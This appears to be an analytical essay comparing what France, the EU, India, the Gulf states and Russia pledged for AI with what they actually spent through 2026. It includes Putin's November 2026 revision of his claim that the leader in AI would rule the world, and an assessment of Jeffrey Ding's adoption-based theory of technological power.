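A minister could accurately cite the first of these percentages, and an opponent the last. The last makes the record look slightly worse than it was, because the phase had six months left to run and some of its grants last five years. But the main cause of the shortfall was delay. The largest scheme, a network of nine university centres for AI, received its first commitments in late 2024, three years after the announcement. Any investment above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months. Although the phase was supposed to bring AI into ordinary companies, the budget for helping them adopt it was €10 million, or 1% of the total.

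France could move faster when officials thought something was urgent. After ChatGPT appeared, the government decided to enlarge Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. It announced the work in June 2023, committed the money that December, and had paid €39.6 million of the €40 million by mid-2025. The machine's computing power more than tripled, but researchers still wanted over five times as much computing time as it could provide.

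France's armed forces may have taken AI more seriously than its civilian ministries. In September 2025 they opened Asgard, a classified supercomputer with no internet connection, which the Cour des comptes describes as the most powerful of its kind in Europe. Asgard, which is not part of the civilian AI strategy, cost €600 million, about twice what the strategy's whole second phase had paid out.

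France was also willing to slow AI development for the sake of independence. In 2019 it created a platform to pool patients' health records for research, including training AI systems, and stored the data with an American cloud company. France's highest administrative court found that it couldn't fully rule out the risk that American intelligence services would ask for access. In late 2020 the government promised to move to a European provider within two years, but it missed that deadline and was still arranging the move in 2025. Meanwhile, the platform did much less than its founders had intended. The Chinese government made a similar choice when it kept American chips out of the mainland.

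Official totals for French spending vary with what they include. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) claims more than €2.5 billion invested in research and technology since 2018. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, puts the strategy's cost at €2.4 billion, which equals the rounded commitments of the first phase plus the rounded budget of the second. Payments under the strategy can't have exceeded about €1.6 billion by mid-2025, even if the state had paid everything it committed in the first phase. The auditors report that France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan, had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, including work outside the AI strategy.

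None of these figures is close to the spending of a crash programme. Apollo took 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of France's GDP would be about €12 billion a year, and the second phase committed about €280 million a year. The spending may still have been worthwhile. France had one company building generative AI models in early 2023 and about ten in 2025, and the auditors credit the government with part of that growth.

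### Macron's €109 billion

Macron presented the €109 billion as France's equivalent of Stargate, and like Stargate it was mostly private money. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, lists €50 billion from MGX, an investment fund in the United Arab Emirates, €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield, and €6 billion from Amazon. Those three foreign investors account for about 70% of the total. The French state has a small role through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which is a partner in one large planned data-centre campus.

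The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, estimated that 20 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost France €250 billion to €300 billion. At that price, the €109 billion in pledges, if paid in full, would buy 7 to 9 gigawatts, more than the minimum of 5 to 6 gigawatts that the group thought France needed by 2028. But Brookfield's investment was to run until 2030, and pledges like these don't pass through the state budget, so public auditors have no simple way to check them.

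SoftBank promised up to €75 billion for AI infrastructure in France at an investment summit in 2026, according to The Paypers' *France secures EUR 93 bln in investment* (2026). The pledge includes €45 billion for three data centres in the north with a combined capacity of 3.1 gigawatts.

Macron announced a third phase of France's national strategy at the Paris summit, and the auditors judged the public funding announced for it to be far below that of the first two. At least €210 million of the funding wasn't new. Of this, €170 million for cloud services and computing was already in another government plan, and €40 million for research posts was left over from the second phase.

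In a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the opposition member of parliament Valentin (2026) mentions another €655 million announced in June 2026 and complains that the post of national AI coordinator was vacant for eight months from July 2025. The vacancy began five months after Macron said France was back in the AI race. Filling one senior job costs almost nothing, so I think the vacancy reflects worse on the government's priorities than a missed spending target does.

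Macron's headline figure grew about seventyfold between 2018 and 2025, while the state's annual commitments to its AI strategy rose from about €250 million to €280 million. France has large budget deficits, and the Cour des comptes says the state can't pay for data centres on the necessary scale, so it is sensible to persuade foreigners to build them. But this fits less well with the wish to avoid depending on foreigners. French law would give the state some control over data centres in France, but their owners would still decide when to expand them and could sell them to someone else.

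### The European Union

The EU set its first big AI targets in 2018. According to the European Court of Auditors (2024), it wanted €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year for a decade. The EU itself planned to contribute €1.5 billion over the first three years and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

The EU's €1 billion target for AI is about 0.6% of its annual budget of about €170 billion. That is more than half the 1.0% share of American federal spending that the Manhattan Project took, so by this measure the EU gave AI a fairly high priority. The sum is small relative to the EU's economy, but the EU is not a state, and its budget is also small relative to that economy.

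Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, started late in 2021. That is 60% of one year's target. The delay affected the whole programme, so it doesn't show that EU officials had lost interest in AI in particular, only that they found no way to protect AI spending from it.

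The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) also criticises the plan itself, calling the investment targets "too vague and not updated" and finding that the Commission's coordination with member states had limited effects. EU funding was supposed to attract private investment, but Eunews reports that the Commission's higher spending on AI research brought no significant rise in private co-funding. Mihails Kozlovs, one of the auditors, warned of "a risk that the winner takes all".

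Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative, on 11 February 2025, less than a year after the auditors reported. She said the AI race was far from over. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total, and the remaining €50 billion was to be public money. The Commission's first contributions were to come from existing EU programmes, so not all of the public money was new.

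The most concrete part of InvestAI is a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest by June 2025. The programme was still being launched when the Cour des comptes published its report that November. The Commission had planned to open formal bidding by the end of the year, but this was delayed into 2026.

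The EU has a better record with smaller machines. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and Stanford HAI attributes most of the growth to a joint European programme for buying them. These computers have been built, and researchers use them. Like China's public machines, they appear to be meant for wide access.

### India

Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit that AI was "writing the code for humanity in this century". His cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission eleven months earlier. The government's Press Information Bureau gives the mission's budget as ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years.

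For each fiscal year, which starts in April, India publishes a budget, then a revised estimate near the end of the year, and then the actual spending about a year after that. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* provides the first-year budget and revised estimate, and Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) provides the other figures.

| Fiscal year | Budget (₹ crore) | Revised estimate | Spent |
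|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not yet final |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

In the first year the government spent 3.5% of the original budget and only 11% of the revised estimate, which officials produced when the year was nearly over.

To work out the share delivered, suppose the ₹10,372 crore was due in equal parts of about ₹2,074 crore a year. By the end of March 2026, two years in, ₹4,149 crore would have been due. If the ministry really spent its revised ₹800 crore in the second year, total spending was about ₹819 crore:

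819 ÷ 4,149 = 20%

The amount delivered was 8% of the full five-year sum, but that figure is unfairly low because big programmes often start slowly. It was 32% of the government's own budgets for the two years, which totalled ₹2,552 crore.

All three percentages are probably too high because they are calculated as if the ₹800 crore had been spent. ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes it as money used, but it is an estimate. If the second-year estimate is as wrong as the first, actual second-year spending was about ₹89 crore, and the 20% falls below 3%.

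Even if the ministry spends its whole 2026–27 budget, about ₹8,550 crore of the pledge will be left for the last two years. I doubt it will spend all of that, because it would have to spend over four times the 2026–27 budget in each year.

Some of the slow spending has an innocent explanation, which is that the mission subsidises researchers and start-ups to rent chips from private companies rather than buying them all itself. The treasury therefore pays only as people use the machines. A slow start could mean that the scheme is cheap, or that few people were ready to use it.

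The budget speech of February 2026 also suggests that India never meant to join the race to build frontier models. The finance minister mentioned AI about 11 times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026), in connection with farming, schools, customs checks and public services, and announced no large investment in frontier models. That emphasis is right for a country that sees AI as a general-purpose technology. But two weeks before Modi hosted a global AI summit in Delhi, the same budget halved the mission's allocation to about $110 million, less than 1% of the $16 billion that India would spend in a year at the Apollo level. India could spend very little on frontier models and still be sincere about spreading AI, but its failure to spend the modest amount it had set aside for that purpose is harder to explain.

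### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, seven weeks after Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl. Its prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid, said he wanted the country to be the best prepared in the world for AI. The UAE has arguably done more since then than was needed to act on this modest claim.

MGX, a UAE fund, pledged €50 billion to France, nearly 10% of the UAE's annual GDP. If MGX paid all of it over five years, it would spend about 2% of the UAE's GDP a year on a single project in another country, five times the share of GDP the US spent on Apollo. But MGX will probably share the cost with partners, and it may not pay the full amount. It also expects a financial return, which the US did not expect from Apollo.

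The UAE also made concessions. G42, the main AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close ties to China. Under American pressure it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Giving up those ties to side with a likely winner fits a belief that AI is decisive, for a country that can't lead. But an investor who only wanted the best chips would have done the same, since the United States controlled the supply.

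Saudi Arabia started later, in May 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain planned to build about 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. The same month, the UAE and American companies announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

The Gulf states have built far less computing capacity than they announced. The first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus, due in 2026, was 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned total. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain. At roughly 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts, so G42's full allotment would take up about a third of the first stage's capacity. Stanford HAI counted 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa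 in 2025. The count leaves out planned and private systems, so it understates what the region has.

The Gulf states therefore have the strongest case among these governments for having matched words with action, though the evidence for it is the weakest. Their rulers can move money without a parliament's approval, but their funds publish much less than European or Indian ministries do, so outsiders can't calculate what share of their pledges was delivered, as they can for France. The Gulf states also have a strong reason to invest that is unrelated to geopolitical power, since they have a lot of oil money and want another source of income.

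### What public contracts leave out

Governments can also be compared by their contract records, which don't depend on what leaders choose to announce. Stanford HAI finds that European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The totals are rising fast. In 2024, Britain awarded $454 million and Germany awarded $207 million, about 40% of Germany's twelve-year total.

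These figures exclude grants, which is how governments usually pay for research, so they understate public spending on AI. France's $320 million in contracts over twelve years, for example, is less than a quarter of what the Cour des comptes says the state committed in the first five years of the AI strategy. In the United States, where Stanford HAI could count both contracts and grants, grants made up 78% of the total. Europe's $3.7 billion is close to the $3.9 billion in American contracts, while the American figure of $20.4 billion also includes grants.

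The records can also overstate spending. Many European contracts are framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum for later purchases. If a ministry signs a £50 million framework and then buys £5 million of software, the data may still show £50 million. Part of Britain's lead comes from Stanford HAI searching several British databases but only one EU-wide database for the other countries.

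### The pledges side by side

The table keeps public and private promises apart and uses payments where they are available. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Pledge | Announced | Budgeted by the government | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million (2023) | Up to £750 million (2025) | – |
| France: first phase, 2018–2022 | About €1.5 billion | €1,527 million, mostly redirected | €1,272 million committed; payments unclear |
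| France: second phase, 2023–2025 | €1.5 billion | €1,055 million | €289 million by June 2025 |
| France: Paris summit, 2025 | €109 billion, mostly private and foreign | – | – |
| EU: own AI funding, 2021–2027 | €1 billion a year | – | €600 million short after a late start in 2021 |
| EU: InvestAI, 2025 | €200 billion, of which €50 billion public | Existing programmes at first | – |
| India: IndiaAI Mission, five years from 2024 | ₹10,372 crore | ₹3,552 crore in the first three yearly budgets, before cuts | ₹19 crore in 2024–25; an estimated ₹800 crore in 2025–26 |
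| UAE: MGX campus in France | €50 billion | – | – |
| UAE: Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | – | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | – | – |

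## Russia in wartime, and Putin's revision of his claim, 2022–2026

Russia fell short on AI spending because of its war in Ukraine, while Britain, France and India did so because of ordinary budget troubles and slow ministries. Russia invaded in February 2022, 14 months after its federal AI project began. As a result, it lost access to foreign chips, lost many of its specialists and had to spend a great deal of money on the war. In November 2026 Putin told an audience in Moscow that his claim about AI and ruling the world no longer held.

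### Losing the chips

Russia depended on foreign chip equipment before the war, and it still makes no advanced chips. Bryanski writes in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* (Reuters, November 2026) that American sanctions have halted imports of the chips Russia needs to train AI models. Russia's supercomputers date from before the invasion and run on older Nvidia chips.

Russian companies rely on middlemen in other countries for everything from high-end chips to ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Buying through middlemen may keep a laboratory running, but it is probably a poor way to assemble the thousands of matching, linked chips that a frontier model requires.

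China was the obvious alternative supplier. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went there in May 2026 to discuss buying the most advanced Chinese chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. China had few chips to spare, since its own companies were short of computing power that year. Some in Russia were also uneasy about relying too heavily on Chinese technology, according to Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions*, which summarises a New York Times report.

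Kazakhstan is another possible route. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh bank, announced a $2 billion AI centre and an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, or up to 2,400 chips if each server holds eight, as is common. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev says that Yandex is Kazakhstan's biggest employer, and he told Putin that Yandex and Sberbank were welcome there. But nobody has said that Russian companies will be able to use the new servers, and Freedom's founder gave up his Russian citizenship and cut his business links with Russia in 2022.

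In 2026 Russia also began to lose existing data centres. Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's that autumn and another that Sberbank was building, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing the New York Times. Putin approved a programme to build data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, far from the front, where disused mines could shelter them. He also signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, a considerable concession for a president who often talks about technological independence.

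### Losing people and investors

Less than two months after the invasion, Bendett (2022) warned in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* that the effects of sanctions and emigration might linger for years. The invasion worsened a loss of skilled people that had begun before the war, though there is no reliable count of how many AI specialists left.

Yury Podorozhnyy, who had spent years developing Russian equivalents of Google Maps and Netflix, left Russia shortly after the war began. He now lives in London and is chief AI officer at Finom, a financial technology company. In the article that Hindustan Times carried, he says Russia "has already lost in the competition". An AI executive who still works in Moscow agreed with him.

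Russian AI companies also attracted little investment. They raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev partly blames the Russian state. In Digi24's *De la primul om în spațiu la regres tehnologic*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Times, he says that managers of state-backed projects may face bribery or embezzlement charges if the projects fail. A sensible manager will therefore avoid risky technology, which includes most AI research.

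### What the war cost and what electronics got

Russia's military budget in 2025 was about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5% of GDP. Those figures imply a GDP of roughly 213 trillion roubles, so matching Apollo's 0.4% of GDP would have cost about 850 billion roubles.

State funding for electronics was far lower, and much of what the government planned never arrived.

| Year | Planned (billion roubles) | Provided (billion roubles) | Share delivered |
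|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 43.3 | 23.7 | 55% |
| 2025 | 40.0 | 15.7 | 39% |
| Both years | 83.3 | 39.4 | 47% |

The 2025 plan was 8% smaller than the 2024 plan, but the money provided fell by a third. Even the full 40 billion would have covered less than one day of military spending.

Electronics includes much more than AI chips, so these sums don't measure AI funding, but they do show how the government treated the industry that Russian AI most needed. A leader who thought AI decisive, and had just lost his foreign suppliers, should have protected that money before almost anything else in the civilian budget. Sanctions may explain part of the shortfall, because they also keep Russia from buying chip-making machines, and a ministry can't easily spend money on machines it can't buy. But that doesn't explain why the government also reportedly cut its "technological leadership" programmes by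 about 38% in 2025.

Funding for AI research held up a little better. Each newly selected AI research centre was to get about 301 million roubles in 2025. The original six centres were budgeted 2.0 billion roubles for 2022, or about 333 million each. The newer centres were therefore to get roughly 10% less in roubles, and the drop was larger in real terms after several years of high inflation.

The war budget is also a better yardstick than Apollo, because it shows what this government will pay when it thinks the stakes are high enough. At 7.5% of GDP, it is almost 19 times Apollo's share. In 2020, when officials cut the AI project to about a quarter of the state funding first proposed, one could argue that Russia couldn't afford more. The war spending makes that argument much weaker. But Russia couldn't have paid for the war and a crash AI programme at the same time, and once the fighting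 began it had little choice but to put the war first.

Some of the 16 trillion roubles also went to military AI, though nobody outside the government knows how much. If Russia devoted the same share to AI as the Pentagon did in its 2024 budget request, about 0.2%, it would have spent 32 billion roubles a year. The civilian AI project averaged about 6 billion a year. Russia's total AI spending may therefore have risen during the war even as the civilian project struggled.

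### What Russia built anyway

Russia has two well-known families of large language models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice. Regnum, a Russian news agency, points out that few countries have their own models, and credits Putin's policy for Russia's. Having them is an achievement for a country under sanctions, but they aren't among the world's best. In late 2025 the top Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

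Sberbank presented a new GigaChat in November 2026. According to the Ukrainian site Glavcom, Gref said it was approaching the leading Chinese models, such as DeepSeek. He runs the bank that makes GigaChat, so his claim needs independent tests. But in 2025 he also said that the "vast majority" of Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI".

Many Russian companies still prefer American or Chinese models. Even Rosneft, an oil company close to the Kremlin, objected to a proposed rule that only domestic companies could develop and train neural networks, using Russian data. According to Charter97, a Belarusian opposition site, Rosneft called the requirement technically impossible. The security services make domestic products less attractive by checking that their answers fit "traditional values". GigaChat, one of these products, refuses to give examples of what Putin's opponents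 say about him.

Russia has done better with AI for war and surveillance than with language models, according to Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) ("Bloomberg reveals Russia's weak spot in the AI race"). The article lists attack-drone control, facial recognition, automated censorship and propaganda bots. The account is second-hand, but it reports these successes even though the outlet is hostile to the Kremlin.

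There are good reasons to believe it. The war moved investment and specialists into the defence industry, and gave the armed forces a large supply of their own battlefield data and an urgency that the 2018 plans for laboratories and conferences had lacked. Software that helps to guide a drone can be far smaller than a leading chatbot, so a shortage of data-centre chips matters less. In his 2017 lesson, Putin predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that prediction has held up better than his claim that the leader in AI would rule the world.

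An army at war will adopt weapons that work, whatever its president thinks about AI and world power. So Russia's use of autonomy on the battlefield is poor evidence that it considered AI strategically decisive, though it is good evidence that Russia found AI useful for fighting. Bloomberg's journalists thought Russia was unlikely to build frontier models. They also reported that the security services, above all the FSB, were gaining influence over AI policy, and that control was taking precedence over economic development.

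The Kremlin paid more attention to AI in 2026, though the steps it took required little sacrifice. In February Putin created a commission to coordinate AI's use in the economy and government, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* ("Vladimir Putin proposed updating the AI development strategy to 2036"). At a meeting in April he linked AI to national defence and demanded that Russia develop and train its own models from start to finish, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). In September he ordered the government to organise central collection of training data.

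### The speech of 26 November 2026

A week after his summit with Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, Putin spoke at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow. According to a translation by the news site Pravda.ru (2026), he recalled having said that a country that led in AI "would become the master of the world." He said the situation had since changed dramatically, and that simply possessing "even the latest generation of artificial intelligence no longer guarantees technological superiority" or lasting development.

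Putin said that to lead, a country must get people and autonomous systems to work together well, and rebuild its management, factories, economy and social services around that aim. He proposed revising the national AI strategy on this basis, extending its end date from 2030 to 2036, and adding a national action plan. The commission he created in February is to draft the revised strategy and the plan.

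Putin then said that as AI spreads through work and daily life, it will become "a public good that is pointless and impossible to monopolize", in the translation by the state news agency TASS. This is a much stronger claim than the one he made in Yaroslavl, where he called a monopoly undesirable, and a more comfortable one for a country that is behind in AI.

Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes Putin as saying that the cost of frontier models keeps rising and that their commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed", which puts the banks that lend for them at risk. He said that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks that would take huge new investments to remove. He conceded that some countries spend far more than Russia but maintained that Russian specialists could compete with anyone's.

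He went further in remarks that the Russian government published around the same time, possibly from another speech. He said companies were planning to use borrowed money to buy computing power that nobody had yet produced and put it in unbuilt data centres, to meet demand that didn't yet exist. He added that the benefits of AI increasingly reach people outside the companies that pay for it. If so, a country could reasonably let American companies take the losses and then use their inventions itself.

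Much of Putin's speech, however, concerned sovereign foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that Russia builds and controls itself. He warned against a situation in which someone abroad "presses a button and everything stops working", and recalled that foreign partners had abandoned Russian businesses. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users.

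He cited research on "subliminal learning" as evidence, according to the text on the Russian government's website. This research found that one language model can pass its preferences to another of similar design through training data. It studied transfer between models, so it doesn't show that a chatbot changes its users' values. It is more relevant to Russian developers who build on foreign models, a practice that is increasingly common, according to Bloomberg.

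The practical proposals were mostly about use and supply:

- The government should work out partnerships with private companies to build data centres quickly, some of them alongside existing power stations, and develop large and small nuclear plants to supply AI.
- Every mobile operating system in Russia should offer users a choice of AI apps, including Russian ones.
- The law should define what AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may not do without a person, and provide insurance against their mistakes.
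- Russia should protect its critical infrastructure from AI-driven cyberattacks, which had surged in October 2026, but avoid excessive bans.

Putin also said that AI could become a still more powerful tool for causing harm, including in war.

### Why Putin might have changed his line

Putin may have changed his mind. The reasons he gave for the new position are respectable, since good models spread quickly and a country gains little from a model that its factories and hospitals don't use. Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026) ("Putin abandoned his 2017 forecast"), a Bulgarian commentary, argues that language models had become a commodity by 2024 or 2025. It claims that the gap between leading American, Chinese and Russian models shrank to a few percent on specialised tests, which is hard to reconcile with 25th place on LM Arena.

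If Putin's belief changed, it changed late or only in part. In November 2025 he called generative AI "key, strategic" and said that leading states were competing to have their own foundation models, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported. In April 2026 he said that Russia couldn't guarantee its security and defence without such models, according to Life.ru. In the November speech he dropped the idea that having the best model is enough to make a country dominant, but he kept the idea that a country without its own model is in danger.

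In 2017 Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and in 2026 he said that owning the newest AI is not enough to make a country the leader. The two statements are compatible, so the 2026 speech can be read as redefining leadership in a way that depends less on chips and capital.

A less flattering explanation is that Putin was making excuses. Stepan Gershuny, a Russian technology investor, told the New York Times that building a serious competitor to the leading models would take several billion dollars or even tens of billions. He said Russian businesses don't have that much money and the government seems to be spending its money elsewhere. Putin therefore had an obvious motive to declare that the contest was never about the biggest model. Trump, whose country has the chips, was saying in the same weeks that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

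Russia's lag in AI can't fully explain why Putin revised his claim, because Russia was also far behind in 2017 and 2019, when he made his grandest claims. Back then a bold claim carried no risk and suggested ambition. By 2026 the gap was much more visible. Companies elsewhere were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Russia's supercomputers were years old. Repeating that the leader in AI would rule the world would have implied that another country would rule Russia.

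A preference for adoption and independence best explains what Russia has done, but that preference was hardly new. The 2019 strategy already focused mainly on using AI in industry and public services. In December 2024 Putin said that Russia should lead in the scale of AI's use as well as its creation, according to TASS. The war made adoption more attractive by making workers scarce. One leading demographer expects Russia's population to shrink by about 820,000 in 2026, partly because of deaths at the front. Putin presented AI as a way to cope with the labour shortage. On this view, the speech brought his words closer to a policy that was already seven years old. He probably corrected the famous sentence in public partly to excuse Russia's lag.

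Russia's goals of adopting AI quickly and relying on its own technology also conflict. Russian companies would adopt AI fastest if the government let them use the best foreign models, as many already do. Insisting on Russian models means slower adoption of weaker tools. China accepted a similar tradeoff when it kept out Nvidia's chips, but it had Huawei and other chipmakers to protect and could expect to benefit later. Russia has no comparable industry, and its government delivered less than half of the electronics funding it planned for 2024 and 2025.

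The action plan may show whether that is about to change. TASS, Vedomosti and Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey* ("Putin spoke at Sber's AI Journey conference") all summarise the speech without mentioning a sum of money. Putin wants private companies to help pay for the data centres, but in the same speech he told the banks that would have to lend to these companies that the loans might not be repaid.

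## Why words and conduct diverge, and whether talk of a race causes racing

Putin's new emphasis on adoption suits a country that can't buy advanced chips. Xi Jinping's government also emphasizes adoption, yet it turned away advanced chips that it could have had. Leaders can evidently say similar things for different reasons, and the gap between their words and their conduct has several possible causes. Each explanation below implies a prediction that fails for at least one country.

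### Talk for an audience

Leaders may make these claims simply to win public support. If so, they would make their boldest claims to audiences that can reward them, and their governments would neglect even the easy steps that the claims imply. Russia fits this pattern quite well. Putin made his remark about ruling the world about six months before a presidential election, at a school event that one analyst in Moscow saw as part of the campaign. His officials then avoided working closely with Russia's best AI company, though doing so would have taken little effort, and he withdrew the claim once it made the United States look good.

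Biden's administration doesn't fit well with the view that officials are only performing when they call AI strategically decisive. Officials who are only performing should sound more alarmed in public than in private, and Axios reported the reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes its account of background conversations with Biden's senior officials, who had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs but made it clear in private that keeping China from getting ahead came first. Talking to reporters is also a performance, and Axios published the account only days before Biden left office. But by then the administration had been restricting chip sales for more than two years, at some cost to American companies.

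### Too little money or too few chips

A leader might believe that AI is strategically decisive but lack the means to act. We would then expect him to take the steps that don't require what he lacks, and to accept what he lacks as soon as someone offers it. China's government instead left some 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. Its companies were short of computing power, but by late 2026 part of the shortage was the government's own choice.

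Wartime Russia is a better fit, since sanctions cut off its supply of chips and the fighting used up its money. But in 2020, before the invasion, officials had already cut state funding for the AI project to about a quarter of what was proposed. The wartime government also provided less than half the funding it had planned for electronics, the industry most likely to ease the chip shortage.

### Companies that already pay

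If leaders spend little on AI because companies are already investing in it, public spending should be low where private investment is high and higher where it is scarce. The United States fits this pattern, with private investment in 2025 about 168 times the yearly average of federal contracts and grants. Russia doesn't fit it, because its AI companies raised only about $30 million in venture capital in 2024 and the state didn't make up the difference.

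Private money can't explain every gap between words and conduct in the United States either. No company will pay officials to stop its own exports, so something else must explain why the agency that enforces the chip controls has such a tiny budget.

### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the fullest argument that a country can gain power from AI without building the best model first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he concludes that leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading new technology through the economy.

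In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to get them into use across the economy. He argues that great powers rise by growing faster than their rivals for a long time, and that a general-purpose technology raises growth only when many industries use it, which takes decades. Inventions also cross borders, and one estimate he cites attributes 93% of productivity gains in rich countries to knowledge from abroad. He concludes that a country that is second to invent something can still gain the most from it. He says observers overrated the postwar Soviet Union because they looked at its research and ignored how poorly it spread the results.

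Ding thought Americans were making the same mistake about China. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a country ranking from the UN's intellectual property agency, according to which of the two abilities each measured.

| Average world rank | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China ranked about two places behind the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. Other measures showed a similar gap. American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms in 2018, and 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

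These figures are old, and averaging ranks is crude because it treats narrow and wide gaps the same. Ding's 2023 judgement that Chinese language models trailed by years has held up poorly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Yet this supports Ding's broader theory. If a rival can copy a breakthrough that fast, being first is less of an advantage, and the country that uses AI most widely has the better claim to lead.

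A government that took this view would set targets for use, train large numbers of ordinary engineers, help small firms, and buy the best tools from whoever sold them. Ding recommends that the United States support community colleges and set up field services to help small businesses adopt AI. China mostly fits, since its AI+ targets are for how much of the economy uses AI, but it slowed adoption as well as research by keeping out Nvidia's chips. France doesn't fit, because its ministers said the second phase of their strategy would bring AI into ordinary companies, then gave 1% of the budget to helping companies adopt it.

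Ding told the senators that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on military power, where being first may matter more. The adoption explanation is therefore weaker for a leader thinking mainly about weapons, although an army can still be the first to field a new system and then fail to spread it through its units.

Another difficulty is that leaders may fund a technology for political reasons. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book, Daniel Drezner calls his review "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Whether or not that criticism is fair, a theory about which countries benefit from a technology can't explain why a particular leader funds its use. Training courses and cheap software please voters and local officials, so a leader might pay for them without any view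 about the balance of power.

### Slow ministries, late money and borrowed plans

A leader may be sincere while the rest of the state doesn't follow. We would then expect him to ask for more money than his parliament grants or his ministries manage to spend. In India, the ministry spent 3.5% of the AI mission's first-year budget, so the obstacle there arose after the money was available. The reverse happened in the United States, where Trump asked to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half and Congress refused, so Congress can hardly explain the gap between his words and his actions.

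A more charitable explanation is that governments are late to act, in which case their commitments should grow as time passes and evidence improves. France partly fits. By mid-2025 it had paid out only 19% of the second phase's promised money but had committed 55%, so much of the rest may follow. Russia doesn't fit, since its commitments to AI and electronics shrank over time. If India has still spent only a small fraction of its five-year pledge in 2029, a slow start will no longer explain the shortfall.

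Governments may also write AI plans because other governments have. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) discusses this as "mimetic isomorphism", copying successful organisations when unsure what to do. The American government published three AI planning documents in 2016, China's plan followed in 2017, and more than 30 countries and regions had strategies by the end of 2020. Imitation would produce many similar documents with little funding, which is close to what Brookings found. It is a much weaker explanation for the American chip controls of 2022, which allies joined later and reluctantly.

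### What researchers have measured

Researchers have separately measured what leaders say about AI and what their governments spend on it, but no published study appears to have compared the two across many countries.

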